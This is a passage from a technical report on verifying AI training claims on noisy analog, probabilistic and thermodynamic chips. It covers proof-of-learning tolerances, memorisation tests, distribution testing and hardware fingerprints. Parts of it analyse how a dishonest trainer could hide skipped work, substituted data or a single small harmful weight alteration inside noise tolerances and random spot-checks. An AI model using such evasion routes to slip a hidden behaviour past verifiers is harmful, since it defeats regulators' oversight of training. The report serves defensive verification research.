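The trainer could read the weights back at each checkpoint, but every reading adds noise. In the running example, if typical weights and inputs are a quarter of their maximum, the largest weight contributes about 21 converter steps when it receives the largest input. Noise of about one step is then a 5% error in a single reading of that weight. Averaging 100 readings reduces the error to 0.5% at best, because the slow part of read noise does not average out. For the filamentary devices that Dupuis and colleagues measured, 0.5% of the starting conductance equals the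 effect of about 140 average pulses. Subtracting two such readings, one from each end of a segment, gives an uncertainty of about 200 pulses. Even if every pulse pushed in the same direction, a change that large would take about 12% of the most accurate training run on these devices.

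## What a dishonest trainer could hide inside the tolerance

A verifier has to accept some difference between its own results and the trainer's, because analog hardware produces one even when the trainer is honest. A dishonest trainer can use this tolerance to hide that it trained less than it stated, used different data, made a small harmful change, or submitted another model's record. The same tolerance leaves much more room for some of these than for others.

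### How much room each false claim has

Leaving out work uses up the tolerance quickly. As in the earlier SciCheck example, skipping a share f of a segment's steps causes an error of f if the steps all point the same way and √f if they wander. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore lets the trainer skip 10% of the steps in the first case and 1% in the second, while a tolerance of 0.5 lets it skip 50% or 25%. (This is a simple calculation that ignores noise.)

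A trainer who used forbidden data can submit the true checkpoints but list permitted examples in place of the forbidden ones. This works only if the listed batch would have moved the weights almost exactly as the real one did. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors from published substitution methods with those from honest repetitions on digital hardware. The substitution errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets the tolerance near the honest error would catch those substitutions.

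Suliman and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks, infinitely many batches may produce the same gradient. They conjecture that finding an exact substitute made of valid examples, such as images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 255, may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models. But they also cite a proof by Thudi and colleagues that near-matches exist for any tolerance above zero if the batches are large enough.

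The verifier's protection against substituted data therefore depends on a small tolerance, but analog noise forces the verifier to use a larger one. If the tolerance had to rise from 0.0001 to 0.1 (illustrative values), a substitute with an error 500 times the old limit would pass. Baluta and colleagues have argued for allowing no error at all, since floating-point operations are deterministic. Suliman and colleagues reply that this is realistic only if the verifier has the original hardware and software. On analog hardware, even the original chip would not be enough, because the noise differs on each run.

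Of the things a dishonest trainer could hide, a small harmful alteration requires the least tolerance. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports that its checks cannot detect small changes to the weights or small amounts of undeclared data. Either could give the model a hidden behaviour.

Noise doesn't make it easier for a trainer to pass off records from different runs as a single run. The verifier checks that the segments connect by comparing hashes of the trainer's own records, so this check needs no tolerance. The trainer would therefore have to place the jump between runs inside a segment, where the weights would move unusually far.

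### Why nobody can calculate the right tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a verifier can choose a tolerance that provably keeps out forged proofs. Honest repetitions contain noise, so the paper treats verification as a detection problem, in which any rule accepts some share of honest updates and some share of forged ones.

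They then prove that a smallest tolerance exists for any share of honest updates that the verifier wants to accept. The probability that an honest update lies within a given distance of the average honest update rises from 0 towards 1 without jumps as that distance grows, so there is a smallest distance at which it reaches, say, 99%. The proof assumes that no single result has a positive probability, which is reasonable for analog noise. A GPU that always returns the same bits violates this assumption, but its smallest tolerance is zero.

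A similar proof shows that, for any limit on the share of forged updates that pass, there is a largest tolerance that stays within the limit. If it is below the smallest tolerance needed for honest work, the verifier can't meet both requirements. The second proof assumes that forged updates follow a fixed probability distribution, which poorly describes a trainer who knows the tolerance and adapts to it.

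A best tolerance exists, but to calculate it the verifier would need the distribution of honest updates at every step, which depends on the weights, the settings, the hardware and the software. Fang and colleagues conclude that constructing an optimal rule remains an open problem. In their experiments, forged proofs that took far less computation than training passed loose fixed thresholds.

As a partial remedy, they suggest a tolerance that scales with the size of the update. If g is the recorded update and g' the recomputed one, the verifier accepts only if

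||g - g'|| < α · min(||g||, ||g'||)

This also limits the angle between the two updates to 2 · arcsin(α/2), which is 60 degrees for α = 1 (calculated from Fang and colleagues' rule). With α = 1, the rule stopped all the forgeries they knew of, though they don't claim it is optimal. The rule would reject honest updates from the noisiest analog training. In the earlier example where noise moves the weights four times as far as training does, an honest update differs from a noiseless replay by about 76 degrees, which exceeds the 60-degree limit.

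Checking only some of the steps would be as good as checking all of them if the verifier had a representative subset, meaning one that contains at least one invalid update whenever the run contains any. Nobody knows how to select such a subset. Jia and colleagues proposed checking the largest updates, but this rule evaluates each update separately and does not guarantee a representative subset.

For re-execution from recorded checkpoints, the problem looks even harder. If a trainer alters segment 500 and continues honestly from the altered weights, segment 501 is valid, and so are all the others. Only segment 500 reveals the alteration. A verifier who doesn't know where to look would therefore have to re-execute every segment, unless some cheaper test of the whole run points to the right one. (This is a derivation from the definition, not a result by Fang and colleagues.)

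Fang and colleagues also tried to build valid records that ended at someone else's finished weights, using less computation than training takes. They did not succeed, but they could not prove it impossible. Even a proof would be of limited use to a regulator, because a trainer hiding a forbidden run has the real checkpoints as well as the finished weights.

### The reply to an earlier attack

Before this analysis, Fang, Jia and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original protocol, had published *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, a reply to an attack by Zhang and colleagues. They conceded that fixed tolerances, predictable selection of steps and public release of the training data all created openings, and that the protocol relied on unverified training settings reported by the trainer.

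However, they objected that the attack let the trainer choose how far apart the checkpoints were, when the verifier should choose this. With 10 steps between checkpoints, the attack failed on one of the image datasets. They also found that honest errors in the attack paper were about a tenth of those in their own, and suspected that Zhang and colleagues had created and verified the proofs on the same machine.

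As defences, they proposed publishing hashes of the data instead of the data itself, and timestamping each proof. They expected the hashing to fix the weaknesses easily. The later formal analysis gives less reason for optimism, because its forgeries do not rely on access to the training data.

Shorter segments would also help less on analog hardware, since they don't reduce the error from fresh noise if the steps wander.

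### How the room grows with analog noise

The following estimates are derived for a network with 1.7 million weights and evenly spread noise. Let S be the distance that training should move the weights in a segment, and suppose that noise in an honest run moves them a further distance R · S. A distance check against a noiseless replay then has to accept any weights within R · S of the replayed ones. A trainer who secretly computed the segment on a digital chip would have almost no noise, and could use the whole distance for a deliberate change.

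If the verifier also projects the recorded movement onto the expected movement, a dishonest trainer has much less room to deviate in that direction. The table assumes that the verifier rejects one honest segment in a million because its projection is too small.

| Honest noise R | Room in any direction with a distance check | Shortfall allowed along the expected movement with a projection test |
|---|---|---|
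| 0.1 | 10% of the expected movement | 0.04% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 400% | 1.5% |

The projection test doesn't limit changes at right angles to the expected movement, so a trainer can still make one as large as the full radius of the ball. Such a deliberate change can be much more harmful than noise of the same length. Noise in an honest run spreads over 1.7 million directions, but a trainer can put the entire change into one, making it about 1,300 times as large as typical noise in that direction. A network that learns well despite heavy noise may therefore still be easy to alter on purpose.

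The verifier can reduce the room for hidden changes if it knows what to look for. For example, it can calculate the direction in which a suspected set of undeclared data would have moved the weights, then project the difference between the trainer's weights and the re-executed weights onto that direction. This test leaves as little room for hidden changes in that direction as in the direction the weights were expected to move.

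A verifier with no specific suspicion can still check individual weights. If it only requires the total distance to stay within twice the honest error, a trainer could change a single weight by more than 2,000 standard deviations of that weight's noise and still pass. If the verifier also limits the largest single difference, the trainer can change a weight by only about 7 standard deviations, and the verifier rejects one honest segment in a million. But this figure assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. The huge natural jumps that Dupuis and colleagues recorded in filamentary memristors would force the verifier to set a much looser limit.

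*OVIG* uses this kind of detail on GPUs. Its verifier compares percentiles of the gradient differences with limits measured on honest hardware, because a single distance can hide a deviation concentrated in a few entries. The verifier checks gradients because later operations, such as clipping, can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. In tests on language, image and diffusion models, it rejected less than 0.5% of honest intervals when the training configuration stayed fixed. None of the attacks tested succeeded, not even one in which the trainer knew the limits and stayed within them while trying to change selected predictions.

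These results are encouraging, but they depend on the differences between GPUs being small. Analog noise would require wider limits, and nobody has repeated the adaptive attack under those conditions. *OVIG* also excludes attacks on the optimizer's saved state and covers only deviations visible in the gradients. A chip that updates its weights in memory may never produce a digital gradient to compare.

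### Repeated bias and single alterations

Suppose a trainer shifts every segment by half the standard deviation of the noise, in a direction that the verifier tests. The verifier can't detect the shift in any one segment, but can detect it at the error rates used earlier by averaging over about 200 segments. The verifier can pick the segments at random from the whole run, because every segment contains the shift.

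But averaging hides a single altered segment. If one segment deviates by 20 standard deviations, the average over 200 segments moves by only 1.4 of its own standard deviations, which is within normal variation. The verifier would notice the deviation if it checked that segment alone, but it first has to draw it. With 200 draws, the chance of drawing it is 13% in a run of 1,560 segments and 0.02% in a run of a million. To have a 95% chance, the verifier would need to re-execute 95% of the run.

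Random checks are more likely to catch a trainer who cheats to save computation, which requires cheating in many places, than one who plants a hidden behaviour, which may require cheating only once. Less noise would make the altered segment easier to recognise if it were checked, but would not make it more likely to be selected for checking.

### What each defence closes

Like the schemes described earlier, *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) requires the trainer to commit to all its weights before verification begins. The verifiers supply the random numbers that select the stages to check. *PoLO* (2025) also ties the stages of a run together by embedding a watermark (a hidden mark) in the weights at each stage. The watermark's key depends on the previous weights and on a secret number from the verifier, so the trainer can't choose it freely.

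Unpredictable randomness can also guard against manipulation of the training data. Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the order of the examples from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated order and unrelated starting weights. The trainer therefore can't design an example to push a particular set of weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when that example is used. The method requires the trainer to have all the data before training starts, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates new data as it trains.

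Random selection doesn't help if the dataset contains a near-duplicate of a forbidden example. *zkUnlearner* (2025) is a scheme for proving that a model no longer depends on certain data. To catch such duplicates, it also requires the trainer to prove how similar the examples' effects on the weights are, so that the verifier can flag suspicious ones. On an analog chip, the verifier would have to flag many more examples, because noise could hide larger differences between them.

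| Defence | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity between segments | Records joined from different runs, or a different delivered model | False work inside a segment |
| Commitment before sampling | Changing the record after learning which segments the verifier drew | A record that was false from the start |
| Randomness the trainer cannot foresee | Preparing only the segments that the verifier will check, or designing data for known weights | Near-duplicate data and altered segments that the verifier doesn't draw |
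| Tests pooled over the whole run | Small deviations repeated in many segments | Single alterations, and deviations smaller than the calibration error |
| Tolerances for each operation | Deviations that would disappear in the total distance of a segment | Deviations within each operation's noise, and operations without a digital record |

Recorded converter outputs would let a verifier apply the last of these defences to each array of an analog chip.

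### Checking what the model remembers

Choi and colleagues also developed a test that the verifier can afford to run on every segment, because it doesn't repeat the training. A model usually does slightly better on examples it has just seen than on similar examples it has never seen. For each claimed example, the verifier calculates

memorization = average loss on held-out examples - loss on this example

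and compares the value before and after the segment. If the model really trained on the example, the value should usually rise.

The test also gives an upper limit on the share of examples the trainer skipped. The verifier sets a cut-off for the rise so that, say, 10% of the held-out examples fall below it. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below the cut-off. If only 2% of all the claimed examples do, the trainer can have skipped at most about 20% of the claimed examples.

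In experiments with GPT-2, Choi and colleagues could distinguish complete training segments from those missing as little as 5% of their data, using 1% of the examples. They also detected records that joined two runs, because the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data listed before the join. They estimate that their new checks take 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Memorisation was stronger in larger models but appeared weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

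This approach could suit analog training, since the verifier can load the recorded weights onto a digital chip without having to reproduce any noise. In the simulation by Dupuis and colleagues, a network learned despite heavy noise, which is some reason for optimism, but nobody has tested whether memorization of individual examples remains measurable under such noise.

Undeclared data is harder to detect with the memorization test, because the verifier doesn't have the examples to test. In the GPT-2 experiments, the test missed added data even when it made up a third of a segment. Choi and colleagues detected it by re-executing the segment and comparing the weights. On an analog chip, that comparison would again require a tolerance wide enough for the noise.

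## When randomness is the computation

A matrix multiplication has a correct answer, so noise in an array that computes it is unwanted. Other chips produce randomness on purpose. *TSU 101* (2025), an explainer from Extropic, a start-up that makes such chips, describes one that takes the parameters of a probability distribution as input and returns samples from that distribution. When it is working as intended, the chip can return different samples each time it runs with the same parameters.

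The simplest building block is the probabilistic bit, or p-bit, a circuit whose output jumps at random between 0 and 1. An input voltage sets the fraction of time it spends at 1. Readings must be far enough apart in time to be independent (Extropic, *Inside X0 and XTR-0*, 2025). Thermodynamic computers connect many random units, either p-bits or continuously varying voltages, so that the network settles into a chosen distribution. Light can also supply the randomness. A perfect single-photon detector that receives λ photons on average clicks with probability 1 - e^(-λ), so a pulse averaging 0.69 photons works as a fair coin.

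### From an energy function to a trained model

An energy function gives every state of the network a number, and states with lower energy are more likely. For units s_i that are each -1 or +1, Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues (2026), in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*, use

E(s) = - Σ J_ij · s_i · s_j - Σ h_i · s_i

p(s) = e^(-E(s)) / Z

The first sum runs over all connected pairs. J_ij is the coupling between two units, h_i is the bias of one unit, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z for n units means adding 2^n terms, but the chip can draw samples without it. It redraws one unit at a time, given the current states of the unit's neighbours:

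P(s_i = +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(-2f_i)), with f_i = h_i + Σ_j J_ij · s_j

This procedure is called Gibbs sampling. For example, suppose two units have a coupling of 1 and no biases. When one is +1, the other becomes +1 with a probability of 88%, and in the long run they agree 88% of the time, which matches the formula for p(s). Units that are not neighbours can change at the same time. To produce an output for a given input, the chip holds the input units fixed while the others settle.

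Training changes the couplings until the samples resemble the data. The standard rule for this kind of network is

change in J_ij = η · (average of s_i · s_j in the data - average of s_i · s_j in the samples)

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the coupling grows by 0.02.

The rule works only if the network has had time to settle. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) explain that a network that fits complicated data well has separate valleys of low energy and rarely crosses from one to another. In their simulations, the images from a single large network improved at first and then got worse, because samples taken before the network had settled gave poor gradients. A chain of smaller networks, each removing some noise from an image, was more stable, and with an added penalty for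 slow settling, its images improved throughout training.

### What had been built by late 2026

Experiments on sampling with physical noise are still small. Jelinčič and colleagues measured a transistor circuit whose output becomes mostly independent of its earlier state in about 100 nanoseconds. In *A Framework for Stochastic Differentiable Programming* (2026), Verdon, Tyrpak and colleagues used p-bits on Extropic's X0 test chip as the random source for two standard estimation methods. The estimates were consistent with those from a software random number generator. Extropic says X0 is too small to be commercially useful.

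Normal Computing, another start-up, produced its CN101 chip in June 2025 and first tested it that August, according to ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026). ARIA, a British research funder that supports the project, calls the test a success but gives no measured speed or energy use. It also says it is still unclear how far the approach can scale.

The largest working p-bit machine described here generates its randomness digitally. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Aadit, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this machine, which spreads a million p-bits over 18 programmable digital chips (FPGAs) and had a measured speed of 10^12 updates per second. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (Chao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an FPGA sampler for continuous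 values that also uses digital random numbers. That paper leaves physical noise sources to future work. The speed and energy advantages given in *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) for p-bits made from magnetic devices are projections.

Jelinčič and colleagues estimate that their design could generate small black-and-white pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. They based the estimate on measurements of the noise circuit and physical models of the rest of the hardware, and they simulated the network on a GPU. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (Whitelam, 2025) proposes an analog machine with continuous units whose natural motion would turn noise into structured data.

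In summer 2026, Extropic announced that its Z1 chip design was ready for manufacture. In *From One to One Billion* (2026), the company promises 269,568 p-bits, a sampling rate above 50 megahertz and power consumption below one watt, with early access in 2027. Amico and colleagues, also at Extropic, expect 1 to 10 million updates of the whole network per second, so the 50 megahertz figure probably refers to a smaller operation. They ran all their demonstrations in software.

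### A correct distribution without a correct output

Suppose a trainer records one sample from 60 fair, independent p-bits, and the verifier runs the same chip again. The verifier's sample will differ from the trainer's at about 30 positions whether the trainer's sample is real or made up, so a distance check is useless. The noise tests described earlier don't solve this, because they check for scatter around a predicted value, and here the scatter is the result. Because every string is possible, a single sample proves almost nothing, and the verifier has to test whether a large set of samples came from the right distribution.

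One way to measure the distance between two distributions p and q is

d(p, q) = Σ_x |p(x) - q(x)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no outcomes in common. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time is at a distance of 0.1 from a fair coin. The total variation distance is half of d, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event.

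Identity testing uses samples from an unknown p to decide whether p equals a known q or is at least ε away from it. *The Broad Optimality of Profile Maximum Likelihood* (2019) states these as the two hypotheses of the test. For m possible outcomes, *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* (2015) gives the number of samples needed as

N ≈ √m / ε²

up to a constant factor. This is the best possible when q is uniform. Onak (2009), in *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently*, credits an earlier version of the √m result, with less precise dependence on ε, to Batu and colleagues in 2001.

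The square root comes from counting pairs of samples that match. Suppose q is uniform over m outcomes, while p multiplies the probability of half of them by 1 + ε and the other half by 1 - ε. The verifier doesn't know which half is which, but it can count identical pairs. N samples form about N²/2 pairs. Each pair matches with probability 1/m under q and (1 + ε²)/m under p, so p adds about ε² · N²/(2m) matches. The number of matches varies by chance by about N/√(2m), and the extra matches exceed this variation once N is larger than √(2m)/ε².

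For 60 p-bits, m is 2^60 and √m is about 1.1 × 10^9. With ε = 0.1, the verifier needs about 10^11 samples. The number of samples doubles with every two additional p-bits, so 120 p-bits require about 10^20.

If a chip updates its whole network ten million times per second and needs 1,000 updates between independent samples (illustrative values), it produces 10,000 samples per second. At that rate, the test would take about four months for 60 p-bits and 365 million years for 120. It would take longer for the same number of continuous units, because 15 of them read by 8-bit converters have as many possible outcomes as 120 p-bits.

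Reducing the allowed chance of a wrong decision, δ, takes comparatively few extra samples. According to *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017), the main term in the number of samples grows only with the square root of log(1/δ). Reducing δ from one third to one in a million therefore multiplies the number of samples by about 3.5, ignoring constant factors.

A verifier who has a second chip but no formula for the distribution has to compare two unknown distributions. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (Diakonikolas, 2016) treats this as a separate problem, called closeness testing. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with m^(2/3), which gives roughly 2 × 10^13 samples in the 60-unit example. The paper also describes a test for which this number depends on the structure of the distributions, which could help with a trained network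 that spends most of its time in relatively few states.

### Checks that use the energy function

The verifier can read the couplings and biases from the trainer's checkpoint, so it knows the energy function and can test particular features of the distribution with relatively few samples. Identity testing of the whole distribution still takes on the order of √m samples, because that requirement already applies when q is known. The sample counts and examples below are derivations.

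The verifier can start by checking the average of each unit and the correlation of each connected pair. A chip the size of Z1, with 16 neighbours per unit, has about 2.4 million of these values. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random averages, about 600,000 independent samples are enough to estimate all of them to within 0.01, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a larger error in any of them. At 10,000 samples per second, collecting them takes about a minute. However, the correct values for a large network are usually impractical to calculate, so the verifier needs a sampler that it trusts.

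Pair correlations can also miss large errors. If two fair bits are independent and a third is 1 exactly when they differ, all the averages and pair correlations are the same as for three independent fair bits, yet the distance between the two distributions is 1. Exact averages and pair correlations for all units would determine the distribution if the verifier could be sure that the samples followed an energy function with only biases and pair couplings, but a trainer who makes up samples doesn't have to follow one.

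A second check compares each unit's recorded updates with the Gibbs formula, which gives the probability that the unit becomes +1 at its next update, given its neighbours' states. This check requires neither Z nor a trusted sampler. If the correct probability is 0.50 but the unit's actual probability is 0.51, the verifier can detect the difference after about 125,000 updates, at the error rates used earlier.

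This check also works for hardware whose couplings are not perfectly symmetric. Z1's design stores a separate coupling for each direction of a connection. Amico and colleagues note that if the two values differ, the network still settles into a distribution, but that distribution generally has no known formula. Small manufacturing differences would probably cause some asymmetry even when the programmed values are equal. The verifier can still predict each unit from that unit's couplings, but needs an accurate calibration. Extropic measures how control voltages relate to probabilities at the factory, so the verifier would have to trust that calibration or repeat it.

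Even if every unit behaves correctly, the network may not. Aadit and colleagues found an example in a six-FPGA version of their machine. When they disconnected the chips, each chip's results were the same at every clock speed, which indicated that the local circuits worked. When they reconnected the chips and ran them faster, units near the borders used outdated states from the neighbouring chips, and the machine's energy fell more slowly per update. Each unit would have passed a test against the neighbour states it had received, but a test against the actual states at that moment could have revealed the problem. Noise shared by several units could also go undetected if the units are tested one at a time.

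The network may also get stuck in one state even when every update is correct. Suppose two units have a coupling of 5 and both start at +1. Both should be -1 half of the time, but each update has only a 0.0045% chance of breaking their agreement, so there is a 96% chance that neither changes in the first 1,000 updates.

Jelinčič and colleagues monitor settling with the autocorrelation, the correlation between states a certain number of updates apart. A value near 1 indicates that the samples still depend strongly on earlier ones. A low value doesn't prove that the network has settled, because it can move freely within one valley and never visit another. The verifier can start the network from several different states and compare the results, but this won't reveal a valley that none of the runs reaches.

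### Checking only the average that training uses

If the trainer uses the samples only to calculate average products for the coupling updates, the verifier can check those averages without testing the whole distribution. For an average near zero, N independent samples give a standard error of 1/√N, or 0.032 for 1,000 samples. The verifier loads the same checkpoint, draws its own samples on a digital computer and tests whether its average differs from the trainer's by more than their combined error. If the verifier draws 100,000 samples, its own error is only 0.003. It can also use the earlier projection test to combine evidence from all the couplings.

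Verdon and colleagues used the same design in their experiment on X0. They changed only the program's source of randomness and compared the resulting estimates.

The error calculation has to account for dependence between samples. If successive samples have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades at a constant rate, 1,000 samples are worth only about 53 independent ones. The standard error is then 0.14 instead of 0.032. The verifier needs the samples in their original order so that it can estimate the correlation independently. Otherwise, a trainer could exaggerate the correlation to get a wider tolerance.

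A dishonest trainer can also select among genuine samples from the chip. It could draw 1,000 batches, calculate the update from each, and keep the one that moves the model furthest in a chosen direction. This shifts the update in that direction by about 3.2 standard errors on average. As with other small biases, a verifier who tests the right direction can detect the shift by pooling many steps, but would probably miss a single selected batch.

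Checking averages is not enough if the samples are used for anything besides computing averages. For example, if the trainer adds generated pictures to its training data, the verifier also has to consider rare pictures that barely affect any average.

### What quantum sampling experiments found

Physicists have faced a similar problem in experiments meant to show that quantum devices can produce samples that ordinary computers can't produce in a reasonable time. In one such experiment, boson sampling, identical photons pass through a network of interferometers and the sample records where they come out. In 2013, Gogolin and colleagues argued that a verifier who uses only the frequencies of the outcomes would need exponentially many samples to distinguish the device's output from uniformly random guesses.

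Aaronson and Arkhipov replied that the verifier also knows the settings of the interferometers. They proposed a score that is easy to calculate from these settings and tends to be higher for genuine samples than for uniform guesses. The verifier can use it to rule out uniform guessing with few samples, but not to confirm that the photons interfered. Samples from photons that don't interfere also tend to score higher than uniform guesses, and an ordinary computer can easily produce such samples by simulation.

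Google's 2019 experiment with 53 quantum bits used a score called linear cross-entropy:

F = 2^n · (average ideal probability of the observed outcomes) - 1

Uniform guessing scores about 0 and a perfect device about 1. Google estimated a score of about 0.002 for its hardest circuits. Distinguishing 0.002 from 0 by five standard errors takes about 6 million samples, however many quantum bits the device has. But the time needed to calculate the ideal probabilities grows exponentially with that number, so Google extrapolated the score from easier circuits.

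A high score also doesn't guarantee the right distribution. A sampler that always returned one very likely outcome could score above 1, though the repetition would be obvious. Gao and colleagues described a subtler method in 2021. Their program divides the circuit into parts that an ordinary computer can simulate separately. It obtains a noticeable share of the experimental score, but its samples are much less faithful to the circuit than one would expect from that score.

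Shepherd and Bremner had proposed hiding a secret in the circuit instead. Genuine samples would satisfy a test based on the secret about 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the best method they knew for an ordinary computer. Kahanamoku-Meyer later showed that an ordinary computer could work out the secret from the circuit's description and forge samples that passed.

P-bits are easier to verify, because the verifier can calculate the energy of any sample with about one multiplication per coupling. The energies of two states also give the ratio of their probabilities without the partition function Z. But a test of the average energy would have the same weakness as cross-entropy, because a trainer could pass it by reusing a small set of states with the right average. The verifier would also have to check for repeated states and missing variety.

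### Replacing physical noise with a committed seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that always produces the same random-looking sequence from the same seed. If a digital sampler takes all its random numbers from such a generator, each sample has one correct value. If the arithmetic is also reproducible, the verifier can replay a training segment bit for bit and compare hashes.

The seed, like the random draw of segments, should come from a public random number that appears only after the trainer has committed to its data, starting weights and settings. Otherwise, the trainer could try 1,000 seeds and keep the most useful result.

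The large FPGA machines already use pseudorandom generators. The 18-chip machine built by Aadit and colleagues also runs on a shared clock, so recording the seeds and the complete starting state might be enough to replay it. Their six-chip machine would be harder to replay because its chips have independent clocks. The trainer would also have to record when states passed from one chip to another. (Neither machine was tested for exact replay.)

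The quality of the random number generator can affect sampling. In the six-chip machine, energy fell slightly more slowly per update than on a GPU, even when the machine ran at a conservative speed. Aadit and colleagues attribute this to the machine's simpler random number generator and less precise arithmetic. Chao and colleagues also warn that correlated random numbers, limited precision and approximations in their lookup table can distort the sampled distribution. An exact replay would repeat these distortions, so a match confirms that the trainer ran the stated program but not that the program samples correctly.

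The main drawback is losing physical randomness, which takes little energy to produce. Amico and colleagues estimate that one update of about 250,000 p-bits on Z1 uses 3 × 10^-10 joules, or 1.2 femtojoules per p-bit. The six-chip FPGA machine's reported power and speed imply about 60 to 70 picojoules per p-bit update, roughly 50,000 times as much. This comparison overstates the energy needed for digital randomness, because FPGAs use much more energy than chips designed for a single task. A custom digital sampler could also store the couplings next to the units that use them, which is one of the main advantages of p-bit hardware.

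A trainer can't save energy by using seeds only for the steps the verifier checks, because the verifier selects those steps afterwards. In optical units that work with a few photons, a seed can't determine which photons the detector registers. The trainer would have to replace that random detection with a digital choice, and would probably lose much of the energy that weak light saves.

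## Device variation as a chip's fingerprint

Fixed deviations make an analog chip's results harder to replay, but they can also identify the chip that produced those results. Digital results can't be traced this way, since two graphics cards of the same model return identical bits. A device that uses its own manufacturing variation as an identity is called a physical unclonable function, or PUF. Because the variation is accidental, even the manufacturer can't easily make a second device with the same pattern.

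### Challenge and response

A PUF turns an input, the challenge, into an output, the response, that depends on the individual device. Before the device goes into use, the verifier enrols it, either by recording its responses to many challenges or by measuring its parts well enough to predict its responses. Later, the verifier sends a challenge and compares the response with the expected one. The verifier shouldn't use a challenge twice, because anyone who recorded the first response could send it again.

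Garrard, Hardy and colleagues built such a device from resistive memory (*Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory*, 2025). Each challenge specifies pairs of cells, with one cell from each of two chips. The circuit sends a small current through both cells in a pair and outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on which voltage is higher, so 256 pairs give a 256-bit response.

The difference between two responses is the share of their bits that differ, known as the Hamming distance. For 1011 and 1001, it is 25%. Uniqueness is the average distance between different chips' responses to the same challenge, and its ideal value is 50%. A distance of 100% would be useless, because anyone could obtain one chip's response by flipping every bit of the other's. Reliability is the average distance between repeated responses from the same chip, ideally 0%. (Some papers, such as *Arbiter PUF* (2025), subtract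 this distance from 100%, so that a perfect chip has a reliability of 100%.)

Researchers have measured device variation in several kinds of chip that can also compute. *Unified In‐Memory Hardware Security Enabled by an Entropy Landscape* (Park and Kim, 2026) uses the column currents of a resistive array with 1,024 cells. *Experimental realization of physical unclonable function chip* (2025) describes a magnetic-memory chip. *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint* (Arnal Martínez, Martínez-Carrasco Romero and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on two copies of a commercial photonic processor with 72 interferometers.

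| Hardware | Source | Bits that differ between devices | Bits that differ on one device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive memory, pairs of cells | Garrard and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.06% |
| Resistive array, column currents | Park and Kim | 49.9% | 0.8% |
| Magnetic memory | *Experimental realization of physical unclonable function chip* | 49.9% | 0%, even at 102 °C |
| Photonic mesh | Arnal Martínez and colleagues | 50.0% | 4.9% |

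The uniqueness values come from only seven devices for the pairs of cells, ten configurations of the resistive array, and two photonic processors. A data center might contain 100,000 chips, and nobody has tested how similar the two closest fingerprints would be among that many.

### What it costs to get a stable response

*Tunable stochastic memristors for energy-efficient encryption and computing* points out that designers try to reduce variation between devices used for computing, whereas a PUF depends on it. Noise that changes from run to run is unwelcome in both cases. Park and Kim's array contains both kinds of variation. Fixed differences between its cells identify the chip. In some cells, the current also jumps between two levels as a defect captures and releases an electron. The array uses these jumps to generate random numbers, but they would make a replay less exact.

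Garrard and colleagues got their low error rate by discarding unstable cells. They read each cell about 50 times during enrolment and excluded about a third because their readings varied too much. They then dropped about 12% of the pairs because the two cells were too similar. They kept a pair only if the gap between the cells' averages was more than twice the sum of their standard deviations. For example, two cells with averages of 1,000 and 1,040 and standard deviations of 5 and 12 pass, since 40 is more than 34. If the standard deviations were 10 and 12, the pair would fail because the gap would have to exceed 44.

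On the photonic processor, a challenge consists of an input port and a set of phases. Arnal Martínez and colleagues measured the light at 27 output ports and 168 closely spaced wavelengths, averaged neighbouring wavelengths in blocks, and turned each comparison between adjacent blocks into a bit. Larger blocks average out more noise but leave fewer bits. With one wavelength per block, a response had 4,509 bits, of which 16.3% changed between repetitions, while with twelve it had 351 bits, of which 2.4% changed. They chose four, which gave 1,107 bits, of which 4.9% changed. With this setting, the largest distance on one chip was 22.1% and the smallest between the two chips was 43.0%, so any threshold between these values would have classified every measurement correctly.

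A verifier who only compares responses can tolerate a few wrong bits, but a response used as a cryptographic key has to be exact. At an error rate of 4.9%, practically every 256-bit response contains at least one wrong bit, so the device needs error correction, which relies on extra information stored at enrolment (helper data).

A simple method divides the response into groups of three bits and stores whether the second and third bits equal the first. Suppose a group was 100 at enrolment, so the helper data record that both later bits differ from the first. If the chip now returns 110, flipping the second and third bits gives 101, and the majority is 1, which is the correct first bit. Three response bits have become one key bit, with an error rate of 0.7% instead of 4.9%. Groups of nine would turn the 1,107 bits into a 123-bit key that fails about 0.4% of the time. Better codes waste less,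 but if p is the error rate, the share of secret bits that can remain is at most

1 - h(p), with h(p) = -p · log2(p) - (1 - p) · log2(1 - p)

For p = 0.049, this is 72%, or about 795 bits. (These are calculations that assume random bits and independent errors.)

### Finding one chip's deviations in a log

Reading a fingerprint from an array can be the same operation as matrix multiplication. In the design study *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), the challenge is a set of voltages on the rows and the response is the currents in the columns. An ordinary training run therefore sends millions of challenges through every array, and a log of converter outputs contains the responses. This suggests a way to check which chip produced a log. The method and estimates below are derived, and nobody appears to have tested them.

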